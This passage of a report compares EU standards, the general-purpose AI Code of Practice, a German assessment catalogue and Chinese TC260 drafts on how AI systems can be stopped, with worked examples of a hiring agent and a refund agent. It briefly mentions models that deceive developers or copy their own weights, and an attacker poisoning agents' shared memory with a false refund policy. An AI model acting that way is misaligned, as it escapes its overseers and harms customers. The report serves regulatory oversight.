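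Only EN 18286 has gone through the whole process. Its Official Journal reference took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard serves Article 17, on quality management, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its stop function works. It still matters for Article 20, because its procedures are how a provider would learn that it has to disable a product. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with a sample of the October 2025 draft, lists clauses on monitoring after sale, serious incidents and nonconformities.

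Human oversight has moved from part 1 of prEN 18229 to part 3. JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the Serbian standards body registered a separate third part on transparency and oversight in March. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that part 1 now covers only logging. By August, part 3 covered only human oversight. The draft on risk management still cites part 1 for oversight, so readers who follow that reference will find the logging standard.

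The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows how JTC 21 has divided up the subject. Clause 5.7 sets functional requirements for interventions by a designated person. Its subclauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, followed by "safe state transition" in 5.7.5. These match points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), except that a transition to a safe state replaces the "stop" button. The new name helps because it draws attention to the state the system ends up in.

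Clause 5.2.2, under risk management, covers speed of response, or the "reaction timeframe". It is at most a page long, which suggests that each provider will have to derive a time from its own risk scenarios rather than look one up in a table. One of the next clauses covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A high-speed trading system would be an example, because a person would always react too late and an automatic stop would have to act instead.

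The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Under retrospective review, someone who checks the hiring agent's decisions every Friday can find and correct unfair rejections but cannot interrupt them as they happen. Clause 5.4 covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer and includes limits relating to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Depending on its wording, the clause could keep providers from leaving customers solely responsible for stopping the system. The clause is especially important because the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from BSI, the British standards body.

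The word "testing" appears in only one heading of the oversight draft, the one on automation bias. The general rules on tests are in the risk management draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a public sample of prEN 18228, lists clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and test reports, and another on verifying risk control measures. The draft defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that specified requirements have been met. A provider that relies on a stop function to control a risk would therefore have to specify what the function must do and then gather evidence that it does so.

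For the hiring agent, the requirement might be that no rejection goes out more than 30 seconds after the stop command. The provider would have to justify the 30-second limit, because prEN 18228 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. One provider could choose 30 seconds and another 30 minutes for a similar agent, and both could follow the standard if their reasoning was sound.

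The draft also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it excludes risks to an organisation itself. It would clearly cover the harm to a candidate who loses a job to unlawful discrimination, but not the shop's lost money, even if the refund agent were high-risk.

### Delays and criticism

The standards are well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 12 February 2025 as the date comments on the risk management draft were due to start. They started on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late. The logging draft had the same due date and went out for comment three weeks after the risk management draft. Work on the trustworthiness framework had already reached national experts in November 2024, according to *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice from StandICT, a project that supports standards work.

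JTC 21's parent bodies responded with exceptional measures in October 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, standards due in late 2026 could skip the separate formal vote if national members approved them at the comment stage. Skipping the vote saves time, but national members lose a second chance to reject a text after the committee has revised it. Even so, the planned publication date for the risk standard has since slipped past late 2026.

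*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), a JTC 21 newsletter hosted by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), predicted that the Omnibus would have little effect on the committee's work. The final law gives the committee more time but could add to its work, because the Commission is to request further standards for companies that fall under both the AI Act and a product law.

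The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, may still arrive just in time for the December 2027 deadline. EN 18286 took about a year to go from its draft for comment to the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18229-3 would get there around August 2027, giving providers of Annex III systems about four months to use it. Those providers cannot sensibly wait until then to design a stop function, because adding one to a finished agent may mean changing how it sends messages and holds permissions.

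Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of JTC 21's process, and the European Commission replied by describing how it ensures transparency and accountability. JTC 21's account of its procedure in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) partly answers the complaint. Ongoing projects are confidential, but anyone can ask a national standards body for details, and every European standard goes through a public enquiry before final adoption.

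Public comment is a real safeguard, but it comes late. National experts had a working draft on trustworthiness for almost 21 months before the separate oversight draft came out in Germany on 7 August 2026. According to DIN, everyone else in Germany had two months to comment. That gave hospitals and works councils that will have to operate the off-switch little time to check whether the clause on safe states would work in practice.

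### The Code of Practice and the model beneath the application

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models turns these duties into commitments for the companies that sign it.

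Loss of control of the model is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. A signatory first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model for relevant abilities and tendencies, such as deceiving its developers or copying itself. It adds safeguards, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model. If a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, the developer must send a first report within five days of learning of it.

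The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Signatories also define much of the test themselves, as providers do under prEN 18228. Two developers could therefore both comply with the Code while using different criteria for an acceptable loss-of-control risk.

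A developer can fulfil every commitment without giving the employer an off-switch. Suppose the hiring agent uses a commercial model over the internet. The model's developer can cut off access, but, as with the refund agent, that does not stop messages already in the queue. The developer also has no duty to monitor this employer's applications. Some applications automatically switch to a second supplier's model when the first stops responding, so an agent built this way would treat the cut-off as an ordinary outage and keep running. If the employer has downloaded an open model and runs it on its own servers, the developer cannot shut it off.

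For a high-risk application, Article 14 makes up for this by placing a duty on the application's provider. Article 25 generally requires that provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance needed to comply. The hiring agent's provider can use that agreement to get a way to cancel requests the model is still processing. The refund agent's model may fall under the Code, but the application is not high-risk, so neither article applies and the shop gets an off-switch only if it builds one or demands one in its contract.

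The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising applications whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. One regulator can then examine the model's safeguards and the application's stop function together. An employer outside the group that uses the application stays under its national authority, which would check whether the employer suspended use in time.

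## How German assessment catalogues turn shutdown into items an assessor can check

The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, but a German guideline has included items on shutdown since 2021. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for checking machine-learning applications. Under item AC-R-TD-ME-06, "Shutdown scenarios", the developer is to work out in advance when people would have to switch off a live application.

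The guideline is subtitled *AI Assessment Catalog*. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute near Bonn, published the German original, *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz*, in 2021, and the English translation followed in January 2023. Fraunhofer's repository lists the translation under a slightly different title, *Guideline for Designing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to its web page, the catalogue is free and serves both developers and auditors.

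The catalogue is a guideline with no legal force of its own. It predates the final AI Act and refers to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, so passing an assessment under it does not show that a stop function satisfies Article 14.

### The assessor's procedure

The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: autonomy and control, fairness, reliability, transparency, data protection, and safety and security. The developer normally documents the application under each dimension, and an assessor judges whether the documentation is plausible, complete and appropriate. The assessor can also run independent tests, which gives the result a higher level of assurance.

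Each dimension is first rated low, medium or high for how much protection it needs. If the rating is low, the assessor can skip the rest of that dimension. Most of the shutdown items belong to the autonomy and control dimension, where the rating depends on how far the application limits people's ability to understand a situation or act freely. Property damage and bodily injury affect this rating only marginally. The shop's refund agent could well be rated low because its most obvious danger is lost money, and the assessor would then never reach "Shutdown scenarios".

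For a medium or high rating, the developer analyses the risks and sets objectives, then turns these into criteria, with numbers where possible. The developer then lists the measures that meet the criteria. Each measure has a label for the evidence it needs: documentation ("Do"), a test report ("Te"), a description of a process ("Pr") or a combination. An overall assessment compares the evidence with the criteria and records any gaps. The remaining risk is classed as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, and a final judgement weighs the six dimensions against each other.

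The item codes follow this structure. For example, AC-R-TD-ME-06 is the sixth measure (ME) in the risk area (R) on task distribution between humans and the application (TD), which belongs to autonomy and control (AC).

### The items on intervention and shutdown

The table lists the autonomy and control items on intervention and shutdown, then the main related items under safety and security (codes starting with S).

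| Item | What it asks for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AC-R-TD-RI-01, risk analysis | The consequences of a partial or complete shutdown, and whether users could take over the work at short notice, including in the long term | Documentation |
| AC-R-TD-CR-01, level of autonomy | How independently the application acts, why that is appropriate, and how people supervise it and intervene | Documentation |
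| AC-R-TD-ME-02, primacy of human action | When users can decline to use the application, correct its decisions or intervene in its operation | Documentation |
| AC-R-TD-ME-03, complaints | How people can complain, who evaluates complaints, and how far a complaint can enforce a shutdown | Documentation, process |
| AC-R-TD-ME-04, roles | Which activities, such as overriding an output, need authorisation, and how to keep everyone else from performing them | Documentation |
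| AC-R-TD-ME-05, supervision | How supervisors recognise a fault, what they should then do, and what skills they need | Documentation, process |
| AC-R-TD-ME-06, shutdown scenarios | The situations that require a shutdown, and plans for short-term, mid-term and permanent ones | Documentation |
| AC-R-TD-ME-07, technical shutdown options | The means of switching off single functions and the whole application, and protection for whatever depends on them | Documentation |
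| AC-R-IE-CR-01 and ME-02, qualification | What users must be able to do, and how they learn it | Documentation |
| AC-R-IE-CR-02, CR-03 and ME-01, information | How users and affected people learn what a shutdown would mean, how to bring one about and who decides | Documentation, process |
| S-R-FS-CR-06, fail-safe criteria | When the application must move to a safe state, how quickly it must respond, and how much damage is acceptable on the way | Documentation |
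| S-R-FS-ME-10 and ME-11, fail-safe strategies | How the application reaches a safe state, with tests that deliberately trigger the move | Documentation, tests |
| S-R-FS-ME-12, human intervention | How people can intervene to avoid an accident, and a stop function if the need for protection is high | Documentation |
| S-R-FS-ME-13, real-world test | A trial of all the safety functions in the installed application before it goes into operation | Documentation, tests |
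| S-R-IA-ME-13, tampering and outages | The response to a breach, which may include a shutdown | Documentation, process |
| S-R-CD-ME-03, emergencies | Emergency plans that the organisation tests and reviews | Process |

The catalogue distinguishes four levels of autonomy, and the off-switch matters more as autonomy increases. Under "human control" the application only advises. With a "human in the loop" it cannot complete any task without a person. With a "human on the loop" it normally works alone, while people supervise it and can correct its decisions afterwards. With a "human out of the loop", as in high-frequency trading, people can only set it up and decide whether to use it, so switching it off is almost the only control they have.

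Item S-R-FS-ME-12 comes closest to a specification for an off-switch. It adapts five properties from an international standard on industrial robots. The stop function must take priority over all other functions, shut down every threat from the parts the application controls, and let people control threats from the application itself. It must also stay active until someone resets it, and resetting it must require explicit confirmation. An assessor can check the last two properties quickly by pressing the switch and waiting. Many servers automatically restart a program that has stopped, and an application that restarted this way would fail.

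However, this stop function is compulsory only for applications with a high rating for safety and security. Its risk area covers injury and property damage from malfunctions, which a hiring or lending application is unlikely to cause directly. None of the measures under autonomy and control requires a test report, so a developer can satisfy the items on shutdown scenarios and shutdown options with good documentation even if nobody has ever tried the switch.

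### Shutting down to protect people's rights

Under "Shutdown scenarios", Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to consider shutting down all or part of a live application if it might injure someone or damage property, or if it violates personal rights or people's autonomy. Their example is discrimination that the operator cannot resolve immediately.

This is unusual because emergency stops are generally meant for physical danger or, in TC260's draft, major security incidents. Article 14 of the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, but it does not require the provider to write down which violations would justify a stop. The catalogue requires the developer to decide this before a violation occurs, when there is less pressure to keep the application running.

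Rights violations are harder to detect than most physical faults. A robot that hits a barrier sets off a sensor, but each rejection letter from a biased hiring tool may look reasonable on its own. The bias shows only when someone compares many decisions, so regular statistical checks or complaints have to trigger the shutdown. Complaints matter especially because the people harmed are often outsiders with no access to the switch. The item on complaints gives them an indirect way to trigger a shutdown, although the operator still decides how far a complaint can force one.

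Shutting down the tool also does less to repair the harm, because candidates it has already unfairly rejected remain rejected, while switching off the robot ends the danger. The developer therefore has to combine the shutdown with the item on human action, which covers correcting past decisions and compensating for them if necessary.

Violations of autonomy are harder still to define. The catalogue assigns a high need for protection to an application that changes the voices of care staff so that patients with dementia think they are talking to a relative. The application causes no physical injury and may comfort some patients, but it deceives them about who is speaking. A shutdown scenario for this application would have to specify who can object on the patients' behalf.

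The operator must also still be able to work without the application. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that dependence on an application can make a shutdown effectively impossible, which would defeat the purpose of human supervision. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters may have a working off-switch but be unable to use it in practice. The risk analysis therefore covers whether people could still take over in the long term.

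### Worked example: a hiring agent that discriminates

The hiring agent used as an example in the discussion of the AI Act scores applications and emails invitations and rejections. It would probably be rated a high fairness risk, because the catalogue gives that rating to applications whose decisions have a wide-ranging impact on personal rights. It works with a human on the loop, since recruiters can reverse its decisions but do not approve each email.

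The trigger comes from the fairness part of the catalogue, under which the developer should choose a measure of fairness, set a target range and check the application's outputs at fixed intervals. For example, the developer might allow the shares of men and women invited to interview to differ by at most five percentage points, and the employer might check this every Monday.

In one week, 400 men and 400 women apply. The agent invites 84 of the men (21%) and 48 of the women (12%). The engineers find that the agent learned this pattern from past hiring decisions, and they need three weeks to retrain and test it. The discrimination cannot be resolved immediately, so the scenario applies.

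| Part of the file | Entry for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Invitation rates for men and women differ by no more than five points; a recruiter can halt all rejections and reverse any of them |
| Scenario: setting and reason | The weekly check finds a larger gap, and engineers cannot remove the cause within one working day |
| Scenario: priority | Takes precedence over deadlines for filling vacancies |
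| Scenario: who acts, and how | The head of recruitment orders the shutdown; the administrator on duty turns off scoring and withdraws the agent's permission to send email |
| Scenario: covering the outage | Recruiters read the applications themselves; the agent still confirms receipt |
| Scenario: expected impact | 80 extra hours of work a week; candidates wait longer for an answer |
| Measure | Separate switches for scoring and email, and a list of every system that uses the scores |
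| Evidence the catalogue requires | The written scenario, a description of the switches, and documentation that someone has checked the dependent systems |
| Stronger evidence | The mail server's log from a trial shutdown, showing when the last rejection left |

The catalogue also has the developer compare the consequences of a shutdown with the damage from leaving the AI application on. Without the agent, reading 800 job applications a week at six minutes each would take 80 hours, or 240 hours over the three-week repair. Had the agent invited women at the same rate as men, 36 more women would have received an interview that week. If it stayed on and the disparity continued during the repair, another 108 would miss out. The employer is choosing between the extra reading and the missed interviews, which can't be converted into a common unit.

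This is a partial, mid-term shutdown. The file should also contain plans for a short-term shutdown, such as holding all rejections for a day while someone checks a suspicious figure, and for a permanent one in case retraining fails.

Suppose an assessor asks for a trial instead of relying on the file. The administrator turns off scoring, and the agent produces no new scores. But the recruiters' screen still ranks earlier candidates by their old scores, and the calendar system keeps inviting people from the top of that ranking, so the discrimination continues after the shutdown. This fault falls under AC-R-TD-ME-07, which calls for the developer to check other components and business processes that use the function. An assessor who read only the file would probably miss the fault if the file did not list the calendar system.

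### What the catalogue leaves to judgement

The catalogue sets no general thresholds, because a limit that suits one application could be too weak or too strict for another. The developer chose the five-point limit above and has to justify it, and the assessor can reject the justification. Poretschkin and colleagues cite machine translation as an area with more guidance. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 on a common quality scale for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The catalogue offers no comparable scale for shutdowns.

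The choice among the catalogue's 19 possible definitions of fairness can matter even more than the threshold. Suppose that 140 of the 400 men and 80 of the 400 women were well qualified, and the agent invited 60% of the qualified candidates in each group and nobody else. The totals are still 84 and 48 invitations, and the gap in invitation rates is still nine points, but qualified men and women had the same chance of an invitation. Under a definition based on that chance, the agent passes and nobody orders a shutdown. Whether this definition is fairer depends partly on who decided which candidates were qualified, since that judgement may be biased.

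The items on shutdown scenarios and technical options also leave stop times open, calling for a priority and a method but no time limit. The fail-safe criteria require a maximum response time, but this covers only the delay before the fail-safe strategy starts, and effects may continue well after that. For the hiring agent, the interval between checks matters most. If the bias begins just after Monday's check, it can run for a week before anyone sees it, so halting the emails within seconds would barely shorten the total stop time.

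The assessor also has considerable freedom in reaching the verdict. An unmet criterion does not automatically mean failure, and a gap may be acceptable if it is small and results from an unavoidable trade-off with another dimension. This flexibility is sensible for a catalogue meant to cover every kind of machine-learning application, but it means two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same untested off-switch.

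An application can also pass before it goes into operation. For processes that deal with later changes in the model or its surroundings, the assessor then mainly judges whether the plan would be sufficient if carried out. The employer's Monday check could be such a plan. Poretschkin and colleagues say an assessment during operation should establish whether the process exists and works, so a buyer needs to know when the assessment took place.

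The catalogue is less suited to applications that combine several models, because it is generally written for applications with one AI component. Assessors can use it to examine several components separately, but it does not cover how they interact. If the hiring agent used one model to score candidates and another to write and send the emails, each could pass when assessed separately, even if the second kept sending rejections after the first had stopped.

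### Other German criteria and use in practice

The German Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the abbreviation BSI with the British standards body, published its AIC4 criteria for AI cloud services in February 2021, a few months before the German edition of the catalogue. Poretschkin and colleagues describe the criteria as covering robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias, but not stopping. They also criticise the criteria for giving no guidance on how to assess whether a specific system meets them. An AIC4 audit would therefore be weak evidence that anyone can switch a service off.

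A more recent German project, MISSION KI, presented a voluntary quality standard and an online testing portal on 26 November 2025, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The standard covers AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it could apply to the refund agent but not to the hiring agent. OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, traces the standard to the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Fraunhofer's catalogue adapted its six dimensions from the same guidelines, but the standard may still lack an equivalent of "Shutdown scenarios".

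Fraunhofer IAIS has used its catalogue in real assessments, but little about them is public. In the foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, reports that the institute successfully applied the catalogue in initial pilot assessments with companies. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* refers to successful tests in "numerous pilot projects". Neither source is independent, since Pinkwart's former ministry supported the catalogue's development, and Fraunhofer publishes it and sells help with assessments. Neither claim comes with a company's name or a result for the shutdown items, so outsiders cannot tell whether an assessor in any of these pilots switched an application off.

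## What Chinese standards require of deployed applications

The draft guide that TC260 released in January 2026 still covers a wider range of deployed AI applications than any other Chinese text. It gives general guidance for every industry, and separate guides for particular sectors will add to it. TC260 does not appear to have published a final version by early October 2026, so the clauses discussed here could change. Some probably will, because the draft refers to the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 replaced in September.

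Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and two state-owned banks helped draft the guide, which they would have to apply to their own products. TC260 also offers it as a reference for regulators and outside testers.

### The draft guide stage by stage

The draft follows an application from planning to retirement, under the general principle in clause 5(f) that final control belongs to humans.

| Stage | What the draft asks for | What is missing for a stop |
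|---|---|---|
| Planning, 6.1 | A plan for monitoring, warnings and emergency response; one-button takeover, return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown | A time limit |
| Design and development, 6.2 | Reliable and transparent models, audited open-source code, clean training data | Any instruction to build the planned stop function |
| Verification, 6.3 | Tests of generated content, physical movement and major decisions | A test of the shutdown |
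| Deployment, 6.4 | Filters for harmful content and injected instructions; access controls suited to where the application runs | A list of the permissions a stop must withdraw |
| Operation, 6.5 | Monitoring of inputs; an emergency plan; shutdown or a switch to a backup; a manual stop where machines meet people | A definition of a "major" incident |
| Continuing verification, 6.6 | The 6.3 tests again, every year and after certain changes | A test of the shutdown, again |
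| Retirement, 6.7 | An orderly end to the service and secure disposal of model files and data | A rule for applications too dangerous to keep running meanwhile |

Most of these provisions contain neither 应 ("shall") nor 宜 ("should"). They begin with a bare verb such as "plan" or "set up", in a list that the draft calls guidance. An assessor can see what an operator is supposed to do, but can't easily say whether an operator fails by not doing it. Clause 6.5(d), on emergency shutdown, has the two characters side by side, probably through an editing slip, since it also contains a doubled 的, a common grammatical particle.

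### Takeover, rollback and shutdown

Clause 6.1(g) lists three measures for intervening quickly in extreme situations. If the shop's refund agent starts approving every complaint, a one-button takeover hands the decisions to an employee, so customers still get answers. Rolling back to an earlier version works if a faulty update caused the problem. An emergency shutdown stops the agent whatever the cause, but leaves complaints unanswered.

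Rolling back software does not fix a fault that lies outside it. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq, gives the example of an attacker who plants a false refund policy in a memory shared by several customer service agents, which then issue wrong refunds. If the shop restores an earlier version of the software but leaves the memory unchanged, that version will read the same false policy. The plan therefore has to specify which measure suits which fault, but clause 6.1(g) does not require this.

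Clause 6.5(d) has a separate rule for machines that share a physical space with people. The operator should provide an easy way to shut them down by hand, so that people can still stop a machine that is out of control. The clause also calls for an emergency shutdown or a switch to a backup, mainly for major incidents. The manual shutdown rule is not limited to major incidents, and a backup does not satisfy it. For example, if a robot delivering medicine in a hospital pins a visitor against a wall, starting a second robot will not free the visitor.

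"Easy to work by hand" is still a matter of opinion. A red button on the robot's casing probably qualifies, but a menu on the facility manager's phone probably doesn't, because the nurse beside the robot can't reach it. An auditor could test this by timing how long people who have never used the robot take to stop it.

The draft also covers harm that a stop comes too late to prevent. For applications that could endanger people, clause 6.5(e) encourages operators to arrange unconditional aid in advance for victims of serious accidents, on the grounds that blame is hard to assign when AI causes harm. This measure is voluntary and does not reduce the need for a stop.

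### No test of the off-switch

Under clause 6.3, a machine should avoid unplanned collisions and move without violent shaking or frequent stalling. The hospital robot could pass with a disconnected stop button, because the test covers only how it moves while working. Tests for applications that make major decisions cover explainability, transparency, resistance to manipulated inputs, and hidden backdoors. None of these tests would show that the refund agent keeps paying after a stop order.

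Appendix D gives some support for testing the off-switch. It describes verification as checking whether the system meets its established requirements, and it calls for developers to cover every safety measure chosen during planning. Emergency shutdown is one of those measures under clause 6.1(g), so a full check against the plan would include it. But TC260 marks Appendix D as informative, meaning that it sets no requirements. A company that skipped the shutdown test could therefore reply that it ran every test in clause 6.3.

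The gap in clause 6.3 persists once the application is in service, because clause 6.6 relies on the same tests. After a major risk event, the operator first repeats the 6.3 tests to see whether the safety design still works, and returns to planning if it does not. If the event was a stop that took four minutes instead of ten seconds, the repeated tests would examine the agent's decisions and its messages to customers but not the stop itself, so the agent could pass them all. TC260 could close the gap by adding an item to clause 6.3 that requires a test of each measure planned under 6.1(g). The operator would then repeat that test every year under clause 6.6.

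### When an orderly retirement is too slow

Clause 6.7(b) requires a service to keep running until its users have moved elsewhere, which is sensible for an outdated product. But the reasons for retirement in Appendix D also include a major problem that repairs can't fix. Read literally, the clause would keep a dangerous application running while its users look for a replacement.

The operator can avoid this by first shutting the application down or switching to a backup under clause 6.5(d), then following the retirement procedure for whatever remains, such as customer records and model files. The draft does not set out this order, so the emergency plan should specify it.

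The concern behind clause 6.7(b) applies equally to emergencies. If a hospital cuts off an application that schedules operations, patients may miss treatment whether the hospital is retiring the application as planned or reacting to an attack. Yet clause 6.5(d) does not mention the people who depend on an application when it stops. The backup option helps only if the backup does not have the same fault.

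### Five risk levels and the maturity rule

Clause 6.1(c) sorts applications into five levels of security risk. China Briefing translates them as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The company determines the level during planning, based on the risks it has identified, the setting in which the application will run and how intelligent the application is.

Under clauses 6.1(d) and (e), each company that builds, installs or runs the application is assessed on the maturity of its AI security capabilities at the stages it is responsible for. Its maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk level. Suppose a hospital plans a diagnostic application at the fourth risk level, "major". The developer meets the requirement with a maturity level of four, but the hospital is only at level two. The hospital must then improve by two levels or let a more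 capable organisation run the application.

This rule addresses a weakness, since even an excellent stop function is of little use if the operator has no trained staff on duty. It also applies before anyone has built the application, when changing operators is still easy. But a maturity level describes an organisation's general capability, and a company at level five could still install a particular off-switch badly. The draft includes no test that would detect this.

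The stop requirements do not vary with the risk level, although graded protection is one of the draft's basic principles. Clause 6.5(d) has the same wording for a low-risk application as for an extraordinarily major one. An operator that wants a faster or better-tested stop for its riskier applications has to rely on clause 6.1(f), which lets it choose safety measures according to the setting, the risks and the maturity of the organisations.

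The word 重大 ("major") names both the fourth risk level, which is assigned to an application in advance, and the kind of incident that calls for an emergency shutdown under clause 6.5(d). A low-risk application could still have a major incident if the company misjudged the risk or an attacker found an unexpected use for it, so applications below the fourth level may also need an off-switch.

### The July 2026 draft on grading

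The January draft refers to national standards for both the risk levels and the maturity levels, but gives neither a number nor a title for them. TC260 released a draft of the first on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would use it to classify their own applications on three dimensions:

- the setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
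- the system's capability and autonomy

They would then grade each application by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. An application's overall level is its highest rating in any domain, so one rated "low" in four domains and "major" in the physical world would be "major" overall.

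Under the Chinese draft, a single serious risk raises the level of the whole application, which in turn raises the maturity that every organisation involved has to reach. Under Fraunhofer's German catalogue, an assessor can skip most of the shutdown items if the application is rated low for autonomy and control, even if it scores high in other areas.

A company can also lower its application's level by changing the design. If an employee has to approve each refund, the agent moves from autonomous control towards supporting decisions, and an error is less likely to reach a customer's account. Letting the agent issue larger refunds would raise the level. China Briefing expects grading to be a continuing process and warns that lowering the grade of a live application will cost far more than designing for a lower grade from the start. A drawback of self-grading is that a company that underrates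 its application also lowers the maturity it has to demonstrate.

The deadline for comments on this draft is uncertain. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on the standard both give 13 September 2027, and China Briefing takes the 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects a great deal of industry input. But 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the release, so a wrong year is much more likely than a 14-month consultation. If the year is wrong, the comment period has already closed. A company that still wants to comment should check TC260's own notice before relying on the 2027 date.

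### Sector guides, emergencies and ethics

TC260 released draft guidelines for healthcare and education in June 2026, with comments due by 24 June, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Under the healthcare draft, physicians remain the decision-makers in medical practice. This rule also makes it easier to shut the application down, because a physician who has been making the decisions can continue without it. The rule helps less if the physician has begun approving the application's suggestions without examining the patient.

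TC260's working group on AI security met in Shanghai on 18 July. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a news item on the Chinese portal Sina, reported that drafts of more sector guides, covering six fields, would soon go out for comment. An operator in one of these fields would have to satisfy both the general guide and its sector's guide. The sector guides are the natural place to set stop times, since a hospital and a broadcaster can each work out how much delay they can tolerate.

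For emergencies, the January draft refers operators to a September 2025 guide on security incidents in generative AI services. The guide's status is unclear, because Appendix A lists it among the documents whose contents form an essential part of the draft, while clause 6.1(f) mentions it only in a note, as something to consult. The guide also covers a narrower subject than the draft. A chatbot operator can use it directly, but the hospital with the delivery robot would have to adapt it to a machine that can injure people.

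The ethics guideline, TC260-005, is less specific. Jiang and Shi (2026), in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*, report that it emphasises human leadership over AI systems. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes it as principle-based and lists its subjects as personal information, automated decisions, content labels, algorithm governance and intellectual property, with no mention of emergency shutdown. Much like clause 5(f), the guideline states that people should be in charge, but it gives an auditor no better way to check this.

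### Agents and the May 2026 policy

Chinese authorities have produced or planned four further texts on agents since May 2026.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on the use and development of agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Government policy |
| Guide on deploying and using agents | Issued 1 July 2026 | Practice guide |
| Guide on how agents interact | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | Practice guide once final |
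| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Planned since 27 June 2026; apparently no public draft yet | Mandatory standard once in force |

The May policy tells developers to improve four abilities, which a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists as discover, intervene, block and recover. "Discover" goes further than the January draft, which has operators continuously monitor an application's inputs. If a faulty update made the refund agent approve every complaint, the complaints themselves could still look normal, so operators would need to monitor the agent's actions to detect the fault.

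The four verbs do not include "shut down". A developer could block each improper refund and leave the agent running, which is enough for an isolated error but not if the agent keeps finding new ways to repeat it. "Recover" matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents change other systems. For the false refund policy, recovery would mean finding the payments made, correcting the shared memory and checking both before restarting the agents.

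The policy sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer that cuts the time it takes to notice a misbehaving agent from two hours to one has improved, but the agent could still issue many refunds in that hour. Part of the reason may be that the policy is also meant to promote agents. According to a commentary on the Chinese news site 环球网 (2026), *为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩?*, it aims to lower the barriers to developing and using agents as well as to keep them safe.

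Users must know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have final authority over them. For the refund agent, "user" presumably means the shop, since customers could otherwise approve their own refunds. An auditor would need the developer to name the person who holds this authority.

### Whether the policy is enforceable

The May policy appears to be non-binding guidance, although some accounts say it became "enforceable" on 15 July 2026. They seem to confuse it with separate rules on human-like AI services, which took effect that day. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* describes the May text as policy guidance and the July rules as covering human-like companion services. It also reports that Beijing still intends to create specific rules for agents, which suggests that no binding ones exist yet. The commentary on Mondaq likewise calls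 the May text a policy document, though one that reflects where regulators are heading.

A company without an off-switch can still face liability under other laws. Mondaq's commentary describes a customer service agent that should only look up orders but issues refunds because its permissions are too broad. Because the company failed to set reasonable limits, it could face penalties under data law and claims for breach of contract and damages. If a compromised plug-in or other outside component causes the harm, having no way to disable it in an emergency may count as a failure of reasonable security management. These are lawyers' predictions, and the commentary cites no court ruling for them. Even so, a company that can show a working stop function and a log of its use would be better able to defend itself.

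### The guides on using and connecting agents

The 1 July guide is the most useful of the agent texts for a company that did not build its own agent. It addresses individuals and organisations, and covers assessing, deploying, operating and decommissioning agents, according to USITO. TC260 took comments on it from 31 March to 15 April and issued it two and a half months later, according to Digital Policy Alert. The general guide, which TC260 released in draft in January, has already taken much longer.

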